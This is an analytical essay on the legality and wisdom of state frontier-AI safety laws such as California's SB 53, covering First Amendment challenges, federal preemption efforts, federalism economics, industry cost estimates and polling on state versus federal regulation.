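The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information, so compelled speech is the most serious constitutional objection to it and the one courts are most likely to answer soon.

The answer may come from a case about a different statute, AB 2013. It requires developers to post a summary of the data used to train generative AI that Californians can use, covering twelve topics such as its sources and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law during the lawsuit. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. As quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the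 required summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose among models. He also found nothing in the statute's wording to support xAI's claim that California was trying to influence its models' output.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the outcome may turn on how demanding a test the judges apply. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* sets out the possibilities. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Bernal applied an intermediate test, under which the state must have a valid interest in the disclosure. California would prefer rational-basis review, the most lenient of the three, although Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that it also told the court the law advanced "an important governmental interest", which is the kind of showing an intermediate test demands. No decision appears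 to have come by December 2026.

Legal experts who spoke to Transformer worry that a broad ruling for xAI would endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 could also be struck down on grounds that would leave AB 2013 in place, because courts protect people more strongly from having to state opinions than from having to state facts. A list of data sources is factual, but a catastrophic risk assessment also contains judgments about which dangers matter and how likely they are.

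Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 would help a challenger here. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material on their sites. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A developer could argue that SB 53 also forces developers to take a public position on a contested subject.

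California could reply that both of those laws pushed companies to judge other people's lawful speech. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it keeps its own product from helping to build a nerve agent, which looks more like ordinary safety regulation. The state also lets each developer choose its own thresholds and does not tell it what to conclude. That reply would probably succeed under intermediate scrutiny, but it is less certain to succeed under strict scrutiny. Even then, the confidential incident reports would be easier to defend than the published risk assessments, because companies in many industries report accidents to regulators and the reports don't require a company to say anything to the public. A court could strike down part of the act and leave the rest in force.

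### What the President has tried

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, is to challenge state AI laws. The order suggested several grounds for these challenges, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold certain broadband money from states that have them. It asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law displaces state rules on AI outputs.

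An executive order instructs federal officials. It does not bind California's legislature or release a company from a California statute. The leading precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) applied the same reasoning to the AI order four days after Trump signed it, writing that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

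Scholars have mostly agreed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes in passing that, despite the order, states' AI laws generally stand unless Congress acts. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which predates the order, goes further, arguing that federal agencies may not preempt state AI rules by mandate, funding conditions or regulatory threat. That is too sweeping as a general rule, because Congress can authorize an agency to preempt state law and often has. But it has given no agency that authority over frontier AI.

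The administration's best reply is that the order does not displace any state law by itself. It tells government lawyers to ask judges to apply the existing Constitution and statutes, and the attorney general needs no new power to do that. This describes the task force fairly, but it also means the order adds no legal argument against SB 53 that a company could not have made without it. The order also called for a draft federal law to preempt state AI laws, and the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in its legislative framework of March 20, 2026, neither of which would have been needed if the order could preempt those laws by itself.

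The funds at risk come from BEAD, a program of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to expand broadband access. The order targets only "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Losing those funds would make an AI law more expensive for a state, but the law would stay in effect.

When the order appeared, lawyers at Epstein Becker Green pointed to the Supreme Court's 2012 Medicaid decision, which held that the federal government may not use funding to leave states without a real choice. That argument is weak for California. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* notes that Medicaid made up more than a tenth of most state budgets at the time. California's BEAD allocation was less than $2 billion, while its yearly budget was more than $300 billion.

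A better objection is that Congress set the program's terms and did not make the money depend on a state's AI policy. The administration can answer that the statute gives the Commerce Department discretion over non-deployment spending. That discretion would more easily justify choosing one broadband project over another than punishing a state for an unrelated law.

On July 1, 2026, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement about state AI laws. The FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that if a state makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers, the developer has to deceive its customers and so cannot obey both state and federal law. A law like Colorado's would then be, in the proposal's words, "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The administration can therefore say that Congress preempted such laws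 in the FTC Act and that the agency is only pointing this out.

EPIC replied in comments on July 31 that "The FTC does not have the authority to preempt state law." Courts would decide whether a conflict exists, and they need not accept an agency's opinion. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's view that its drug labels overrode state lawsuits. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had already repealed the law that the FTC's proposal used as an example. Even if a court adopted the FTC's theory in full, SB 53 would probably be unaffected, since it does not require a model to change any answer. The FTC's statement was still a proposal in late November.

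In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah legislators to oppose HB 286, Doug Fiefia's bill on safety protocols. The letter had no legal effect, but Utah is a Republican state, so its legislators had reasons to listen to a Republican president. Utah has not enacted the bill, though many bills fail without White House opposition. Democratic officials in California, New York and Illinois had less reason to comply, and Illinois passed its law in the following months.

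According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, a Justice Department memorandum of October 13, 2026 moved the litigation task force's work to a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which also coordinates criminal cases and deals with foreign misuse of AI. The new task force will coordinate the department's civil suits over AI, so the administration has kept the option of suing states.

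### Colorado, Minnesota and the Justice Department

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. It argued that the law would force it to retrain its model Grok to suit the state's views, and that key terms were too vague. The company, based in Palo Alto with no Colorado office, also objected to the law's reach over work done entirely outside the state (Cahill 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). After *Ross*, that last claim faces much the same difficulty as it would against SB 53.

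The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first litigation move against state AI regulation. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the department claimed that Colorado's act violated equal protection because it exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department's own complaint did not rely on the executive order or the Commerce Clause. California's frontier act, SB 53, has no such exemption, so this argument could not be used against it.

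The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated April 27, delayed enforcement of the act without considering whether it was constitutional. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a joint motion in which the state had agreed to hold off, because a pause would save the parties money and the court effort, would not harm outsiders and served the public interest. The order is consistent with both press accounts. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) describes a ruling that delayed enforcement, and Broadband Breakfast writes that Colorado rewrote the act before any court ruled on the suits.

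Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on May 14. It relies more on notices to consumers and, according to EPIC, drops important safety and testing requirements. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the April order covers it too. Under that order, the attorney general may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, and xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for one. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the hearing on those rules was set for October 26 and that the suspension still applied. If the court ruled in March 2027, the state could not punish a company for breaking the new law in January. Colorado agreed to this pause, which gave xAI much of what it would have gained from a preliminary injunction.

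Minnesota fought its case and has so far done worse. Its law, which took effect on August 1, 2026, makes companies liable if their tools let users turn a real person's picture into a fake nude image, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on First Amendment grounds three days before the law took effect. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a statement arguing that the law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

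On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank declined to block Minnesota's law during the lawsuit. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that he faulted xAI for waiting three months to sue and found that the public interest strongly favored the state. The Eighth Circuit appeals court suspended the law on October 2 while the lawsuit continues, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The suspension does not settle whether the law is constitutional. It is also weak evidence about SB 53, because Minnesota restricts the images a product can make, while California mostly requires companies to explain and follow their own safety plans.

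A federal statute can override a state AI law that conflicts with it. In 2025 a federal judge in Sacramento threw out a California law on election deepfakes because it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He struck down a companion law under the First Amendment. As of December 2026, no court appears to have held that an executive order, a White House letter or an FTC policy statement can override a state AI law.

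## Should a few states decide for everyone?

A state can have the legal power to make a decision and still be the wrong government to make it. Economists have long studied which decisions to leave to local governments, mostly for pollution and public services. Their theory suggests leaving catastrophic AI risk to a national government, but only if that government addresses the risk.

### When local choice works best

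The best-known result is the decentralization theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates published in 1972. Suppose a public service benefits only the people of the place that provides it, and costs the same whether a local or a central government provides it. If each local government chooses the level that suits its own residents best, total welfare will be at least as high as under any single national level, and higher where tastes differ. Any town could choose the national level, so it departs from that level only when its residents gain, and nobody outside the town loses.

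The theorem therefore holds only if there are no spillovers, meaning costs or benefits that fall on people outside the jurisdiction. *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates 2001) gives local drinking water and refuse collection as services that come close to this condition. Carbon dioxide is at the other extreme. Oates writes environmental quality in place *i* as Q*i* = f(E), where E is the country's total emissions. A ton has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so no town controls its own climate, and each has little reason to pay for cuts that mostly help others. For such pollutants, Oates wanted the central government to set the standard at the point where the cost of a little more protection equals its total value to everyone in the country.

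Catastrophic AI risk is much closer to carbon dioxide than to drinking water because the harm crosses state lines. A virus that someone designs with a model's help can spread from Ohio to every other state, and a model trained in San Francisco can assist an attacker anywhere. *Thinking about Environmental Federalism*, published in Resources, recommends giving a task to the smallest jurisdiction that contains its benefits and costs. For an engineered pandemic, that jurisdiction is at least the United States and arguably the world, in which case Congress's jurisdiction would also be too small.

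Local choice also loses its main advantage here, which is satisfying different preferences. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults. In the most Republican states, 74 percent wanted certain AI programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 85 percent in the most Democratic states. The question concerned programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, so it is only a rough guide to opinion on frontier models, but it suggests that the difference between these states is fairly small. Even if the difference were larger, the states could not each have the rule they preferred, because developers tend to follow one set of rules nationwide.

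None of this proves that Congress would do better than the states in practice. In the theory, the central government weighs everyone's interests and then acts, but Congress has passed nothing on frontier models. According to *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007), larger spillovers can even increase the advantage of letting local governments decide how much to spend on a public good, if they would spend more than the central government would. That analysis concerns public spending, but the same reasoning applies to AI laws. If only California acts on a danger that threatens everyone, people in Ohio are better off the more California's law protects them.

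### A worked example

Suppose a state with a tenth of the country's population is considering a safety rule that would prevent 30 units of expected loss nationwide, for example by removing a 1 percent chance of losing 3,000 units. The benefit is spread evenly across the population, so the state's own residents gain 3 units. Its legislators count only gains and costs within the state.

| | Cost to the country | Cost to the state | Net result for the state | What the state does | Net result for the country |
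|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap rule, cost spread evenly | 10 | 1 | Gain of 2 | Adopts it | Gain of 20 |
| Cheap rule, state hosts the developers | 10 | 5 | Loss of 2 | Declines | Forgoes a gain of 20 |
| Expensive rule, cost falls mostly elsewhere | 40 | 2 | Gain of 1 | Adopts it | Loss of 10 |

Let B and C be the rule's total benefit and cost, and let *b* and *c* be the state's shares of them. The country gains if B is greater than C, but the state adopts the rule if *b*B is greater than *c*C. The two tests always give the same result when the shares are equal. A state whose share of the cost is larger than its share of the benefit will reject some rules that would help the country, and a state whose share of the cost is smaller will adopt some that harm it.

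California most resembles the example's host state. It has a little over a tenth of the country's people and several of the largest developers, so the example predicts that it would be too lenient. It passed SB 53 anyway, most likely because the act costs very little, since the major developers already published safety frameworks. If a rule costs the country 2 units and California bears half of that, the state still gains 2. Newsom's veto of the more demanding SB 1047 fits this account, although he gave other reasons for it and legislators care about more than their own state's gains and losses.

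New York and Illinois bear less of the cost of their AI laws, so they are more likely to approve an expensive rule that harms the country overall. Illinois's audit requirement is the main concern, because most of the companies that will pay for the audits are based elsewhere. Whether the audits are a mistake depends on how much loss they prevent, which nobody has measured.

States may also choose weak rules to attract employers. Oates describes models in which this competition does no harm, but only under strict conditions. For example, each government must be too small to affect the national market for capital, and it must not act strategically toward its neighbors. When economists loosen those conditions, states in the models often set standards that are too lax. Frontier AI laws leave less room for this competition than pollution laws do. A factory can escape a state's pollution rules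 by moving to Texas, but a developer that moved there would still have to follow New York's AI law as long as New Yorkers used its models.

When a state's AI law has national reach, a rule that is too strict is harder to correct than one that is too lenient. If California declines to pass a good rule, New York can pass it, and developers will probably follow it everywhere. But no other state can undo a bad rule that New York passes, so companies must wait for Congress, a court or New York itself to change it.

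### Voters outside the state

A voter in Ohio cannot remove a California legislator, but may get a model later or pay more for it because of a law that legislator wrote. Companies may be willing to follow that law nationwide, but they obey because disobedience is expensive, and their compliance doesn't show that Ohioans have agreed to it. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Yiyang Mei and Michael Broyde make the same argument about European rules that American companies follow.

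Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has left them no alternative. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes the legal journal Just Security's view that Congress was unlikely to meaningfully regulate private AI soon and that states had "stepped into the vacuum". Ohio's voters also have an indirect say, since they elect members of Congress, who can override California's laws if they have the votes. But Congress's failure to override a law does not amount to those voters' consent, because bills fail for many reasons besides satisfaction with current law.

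Hung (2026) calls the Senate's July 2025 vote against the moratorium a clear rejection of the federal attempt to stop the states. The vote is poor evidence that senators wanted California to lead on frontier models. Newsom had not yet signed SB 53, and the moratorium offered no federal rules in exchange. It also covered far more than frontier AI. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites the advocacy group Public Citizen's count of at least 200 affected laws, from deepfake bans to rules for self-driving vehicles. A senator might have voted to save those laws while disliking California's influence over the largest developers.

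According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. Their opposition does not commit them to accepting California's rules. The governors were defending their own states' power when they objected to stripping "the right of any state to regulate this technology".

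The objection about consent is weak against SB 53 as it stands, because publishing a framework barely changes what someone in Ohio can do with a model. The objection would be much stronger if a state stopped a model's release, since people outside that state would lose access because of a decision by officials they didn't elect.

### A patchwork that mostly matches

Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a joint letter to Congress, says "growing regulatory fragmentation" threatens national security and asks Congress to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, gave more concrete examples on the December panel that Keith reported. He said some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. States might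 also define AI products differently, and the cost of complying with all the definitions could drive smaller companies out of some states.

Those problems are real for the companies that face them, but the frontier laws do not cause them. The three acts largely agree, and their heaviest duties spare smaller companies. The main difference is Illinois's audits, which add an expense but do not require anything the other two states forbid.

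Schruers's argument is stronger as a prediction. The three laws match because legislators chose to copy one another, and a fourth legislature could choose otherwise. Congress has dealt with this risk in other industries. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as national rules that brought uniformity to new markets. The Center for American Progress (2025) replies that the tax act was narrow and good preemption laws often come with strong federal protections. It prefers a federal floor modeled on the Clean Air Act. These precedents support a federal standard for frontier models better than they support removing state laws before one exists.

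### Experiments that cross state lines

Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the same panel, called the states "laboratories of democracy". The idea comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1932 dissent that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". A state law that companies follow everywhere does not meet that condition.

State and local experiments can be useful even when the harm crosses borders. In *Environmental Federalism*, Oates describes how states and cities tried out emissions trading, in which polluters buy and sell permits, under the Clean Air Act. These trials showed that the approach worked and exposed flaws in its design. Oates doubts that Congress would otherwise have created its successful 1990 trading program for sulfur emissions, which cause acid rain. No state could solve that problem alone, because acid rain also falls on neighboring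 states, but the trials still helped officials learn how to write a rule for it.

State AI laws can show how rules work in practice. Illinois may show whether qualified auditors exist and what they charge, and New York may show how many of the incidents companies report within 72 hours are false alarms. A failed experiment of this kind would waste money but would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

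The states will learn much less about whether their laws prevent catastrophes. Such events are too rare for useful statistics, and because the largest developers follow the laws everywhere, there are no unregulated states to compare. Even small differences between the laws may disappear in practice. If developers send California their incident reports by New York's earlier deadline, officials may never learn what difference California's longer deadline would have made.

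### Speed and second thoughts

States have moved faster than Congress. Governors signed all three frontier laws within ten months. Fiefia objects to a three-year preemption clause in Congress partly because, he said, the technology changes so quickly that three years is "a lifetime in AI."

Laws passed quickly also need to be revised soon after. New York rewrote its act before it took effect, and Colorado delayed its law on biased decisions, then replaced it before enforcing it. Companies that prepared early for either law may have wasted some of that work.

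Federal policy has not been much steadier. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. An act of Congress would last longer than an executive order, which would help companies plan, but a mistake in it would also last longer. The best answer is probably a federal statute that leaves thresholds and reporting forms to an agency, since those are the parts most likely to need changing.

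### The $600 billion estimate

Industry groups often estimate the cost of the patchwork of state AI laws. The most prominent figure comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which estimates what preemption would save the federal government through 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

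About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contracts. CCIA starts from the $1.3 trillion the government would spend on professional services over a decade. It assumes that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive, and that uniform rules would increase AI use by 20 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a 3 percent saving. CCIA did not base the 20 percent figure on a measurement of any state law.

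The other $561 billion would come from higher tax revenue. CCIA uses a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. It phases the gain in from 2026 and multiplies each year's amount by 17.3 percent, the historical share of GDP that the federal government collects.

The arithmetic is right, but CCIA credits preemption with the entire effect of AI that Penn Wharton estimated, as if AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws stood. CCIA's own text claims only that adoption would slow significantly. If uniform rules raised adoption by 20 percent, as the contract estimate assumes, and the economic gains rose in proportion, preemption would account for one-sixth of the gains and about $94 billion in extra tax revenue. That figure would still rest on an untested assumption, and it would cover every kind of state AI law.

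Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total savings at up to $269 billion. The contract savings were higher then, at $65 billion, but the tax revenue was only $204 billion. The total later more than doubled, mainly because CCIA switched forecasts of AI's economic effect. Neither version measures what state laws cost or subtracts any harm they might prevent. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure is not an independent estimate.

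CCIA also counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its numbers come from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on July 10 of that year. The 131 do not include the year's only two frontier laws, California's and New York's, because both were enacted later. The bills introduced presumably include several on frontier models, but CCIA does not count them separately.

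California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier acts, together enacted nine of the 131 laws. Texas alone enacted 12, and North Dakota and Utah enacted ten each. A company concerned about the number of AI laws therefore has more reason to worry about other states than about the three with frontier acts.

Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output under SB 24-205. The projection has a similar limitation, because that law dealt with biased decisions and had little in common with SB 53.

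### What voters prefer

Polls on state and federal AI rules give very different results depending on the question. The most neutral wording is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In February and March 2026, the center asked 1,330 adults from a panel it had recruited by random sampling whether the federal government or state governments "should take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence". Of these, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were not sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose the federal government (57 percent to 47 percent).

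That preference does not seem to come from confidence in the current government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), a survey from the same February, found that Democrats were more doubtful than Republicans that the federal government could regulate AI effectively.

People can also want both federal leadership and state involvement. Balara (2026) reports a Fox News poll of registered voters in which 51 percent gave the federal government "a great deal of responsibility" for addressing AI and 39 percent gave the states the same, with respondents able to choose both.

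Two polls from November 2025 show how much wording matters. TechNet, a technology trade group, had Morning Consult survey 1,978 registered voters for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025). Given a choice between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own", 71 percent chose the national policy. The question had no "not sure" option and followed others about China winning the AI race. The figure rose to 75 percent after a series of mostly one-sided statements about the harm of fragmented rules.

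In a November YouGov survey for the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, 57 percent of voters opposed using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", 19 percent supported it and 24 percent were unsure. *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, the institute's report on its poll that June, gives almost the same result, with 55 percent of 763 voters opposing the moratorium and 18 percent supporting it. The November wording could have increased opposition, since some voters may dislike attaching unrelated provisions to a military bill.

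These results can all be true because the polls worded their questions differently. TechNet offered voters a national policy, while the Institute for Family Studies described a ban on state rules and mentioned nothing to replace them. Opponents of preemption have used loaded wording too. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 70 percent of 1,022 voters opposed barring state rules, but the statement they judged gave the danger to children as the reason to oppose a ban.

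TechNet came closest to asking whether a few states should decide for everyone. It asked 1,020 people, about half its sample, whether they agreed that "large states like California or Texas" should not control how AI products develop elsewhere in the United States. Sixty percent agreed and 23 percent disagreed. The statement is easy to agree with because it mentions neither safety nor the lack of a federal law.

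For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 through opt-in online panels, which are less reliable than random samples. Half chose a middle position, letting states regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, 16 percent would bar them from regulating AI, and 14 percent were unsure. The institute adds the first two groups and reports that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But one could also add the first group to the 16 percent who would bar state regulation and conclude that 66 percent want Congress to have the final say. The answers do not show whether respondents want stricter state laws to survive once Congress has acted.

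## Why might national security experts judge frontier AI risks better than state legislators?

Some opponents of state AI laws argue that state legislators know too little to deal with catastrophic risks, and that federal specialists know more because they can see classified evidence. This argument is strongest for questions about foreign adversaries and certain weapons, and much weaker as a reason to stop California from requiring a company to publish its safety plans.

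### The letters against SB 1047

The argument took shape in August 2024, as SB 1047 neared its final votes. The bill gave the state a larger role than today's laws do. Its spring version would have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Scott Wiener on August 7. In her letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted, she cited the committee's "extensive experience with AI", including its work on one of the first federal AI laws. But she mainly argued that nobody knew enough yet. She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the bill relied on federal guidance and standard tests that did not exist. She also saw little scientific evidence of mass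 casualties from advanced models.

Fortune (2024) reports that eight House members then urged Newsom to veto the bill and that Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) described their qualifications in a letter to the speaker of the State Assembly. They wrote that the science committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with a major focus on AI risks, and that its Democratic staff were mainly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts. Both had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules against federal preemption, but they thought the states should defer to Congress on this subject.

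OpenAI came closer to arguing from security expertise. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were "best managed by the federal government" (OpenAI, 2024). The agencies he listed included the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the defense and intelligence agencies. He also warned that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understood these risks, every agency would have too few of them. He did not mention classified evidence.

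Lofgren and Kwon gave different reasons that are hard to reconcile. If, as Lofgren argued, the science was too immature for California to legislate, federal agencies lacked it too, which supports doing research or waiting. Kwon assumed that those agencies already knew enough to manage the risks. Both could be right if federal agencies knew little but still more than the state did, though neither tried to show this in their letters.

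### Classified access enters the argument

By early 2026, the case for national security experts included their access to secret evidence. The Fox News opinion article *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) claimed that states acting alone often have to rely on liability after harm has occurred, and that prevention requires expertise and "classified systems that only the federal government possesses". SB 53, which the article praises, is a counterexample because it makes developers plan for catastrophes in advance and adds little new liability.

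In his July post on reverse federalism, Lehane gave "access to classified systems" as one reason to leave security decisions and technical reviews to federal experts. He wrote that states should not be "making national security decisions on behalf of the whole country". He supports the three existing state laws, so he was mainly objecting to what states might do next.

The White House had used a broader version of this argument in March. Reyner (2026), in *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws*, reports that the White House called state-by-state regulation inappropriate in its legislative framework because AI development crosses state lines and is closely tied to national security and foreign policy. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, also want Congress to control the technology because of its importance to security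 and foreign relations. This argument is about which government is responsible for the country's defense, so it would hold even if members of Congress understood AI no better than state senators do.

### The replies, and who gains

Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered Lofgren's letter four days later. Wiener wrote that apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks". He disputed that the dangers were hypothetical, citing the developers' own reports and a biologist who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. He pointed out that the bill left the testing to developers and that its standards could change with the science. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until standards were completely clear.

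He replied more sharply to OpenAI, saying that the company's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Payment Expert (2024) reports that he agreed Congress would ideally handle the matter but doubted that it would.

Many state officials still take that position. On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association said Washington should oversee risks of national and international scope, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws* (Steele, 2026) reports that nearly half the state attorneys general, also citing national security, asked Congress in September to regulate AI immediately without preempting state law. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein,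 2026) argues that states have a moral duty to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. People who hold this view can concede that federal experts know more, because they object that the federal government has not used that knowledge to write a statute.

The advocacy group Encode has mostly attacked OpenAI's motives. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's law, though its support for Illinois's audits pleasantly surprised him. He was speaking before Lehane's July post and did not discuss classified access. His criticism raises the suspicion that OpenAI doubts a state's competence only when it dislikes the state's bill. A more charitable explanation is that the laws OpenAI now supports ask much less of state officials than SB 1047 did.

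Everyone in this dispute had something to gain. OpenAI stood to avoid binding duties and liability under SB 1047. It was also working with the agencies it recommended. In a letter from Senator Schatz's office (2024), senators noted that the company was partnering with national security and defense agencies on cybersecurity tools. OpenAI has since agreed with the Pentagon to deploy its models in classified environments. Its president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that wants a federal framework to override state rules. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, concludes that what matters to the company is who writes the rules.

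Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley and warned that SB 1047 might lead companies to leave California. The bill was vetoed, so her prediction was never tested. Federal legislation would also go through committees like hers. Wiener wanted his bill to pass, and in 2025 he announced a run for Pelosi's House seat, so a national reputation on AI was useful to him. Calvin was defending his own work. Encode describes him as a central figure behind SB 53, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him over it. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false.

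### The argument step by step

Neither Lehane nor the White House sets out the whole argument. To get from classified access to a limit on state power, it needs roughly four premises:

1. The decisive evidence about frontier AI risks is classified.
2. Only specialists with security clearances can read it.
3. The people who can read the evidence judge the risks best.
4. The best judges should make the decisions.

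#### How much of the evidence is secret?

Some of the information needed to judge frontier AI risks is classified. A tester without access to the details of how nuclear weapons work may be unable to tell whether a model's advice on building one is right. Intelligence agencies may know that a particular terrorist group has been looking for a biologist, but they will not publish that information.

But the evidence that alarmed members of Congress in 2026 was public. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to act quickly on AI, citing incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports. Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but these ten complained that they had to depend on companies' "self-selected public reporting". The companies held the evidence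 they wanted. A security clearance does not give officials access to a developer's training logs, but a law that requires incident reports can at least get them a summary of what went wrong.

The government has also chosen to keep some evidence secret. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to maintain a "classified benchmarking process" for judging models' hacking abilities (quoted by the America First Policy Institute). In August, the White House declined to publish its framework for testing models. Safety advocates criticized the secrecy, according to Semafor, though its columnist suspected that the government had little to hide because the work had barely begun. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unclear who could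 see the framework.

There are good reasons to keep parts of such tests secret, since a published list of attack problems could help attackers, or developers could train their models on it. But if state officials lack evidence because the federal government classified its test results, that is a consequence of federal policy and little indication of how well those officials would judge the results if they saw them.

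#### Who can read it?

A security clearance is an official finding that a person may be given classified information. The person must also need the information for their work. A clearance does not measure whether its holder understands AI, and many people who understand it have never applied for one.

Secret evidence is also available to some people outside the national security agencies. Members of Congress have access because of their office, without the background investigation that their staff must pass. A 2010 executive order lets governors receive classified information without such an investigation too, and federal agencies can clear other state officials who need it. The federal government could therefore brief a few officials in California, New York and Illinois. Briefing whole legislatures would be harder, and a legislator who learned something in a secret briefing could not repeat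 it in a public debate.

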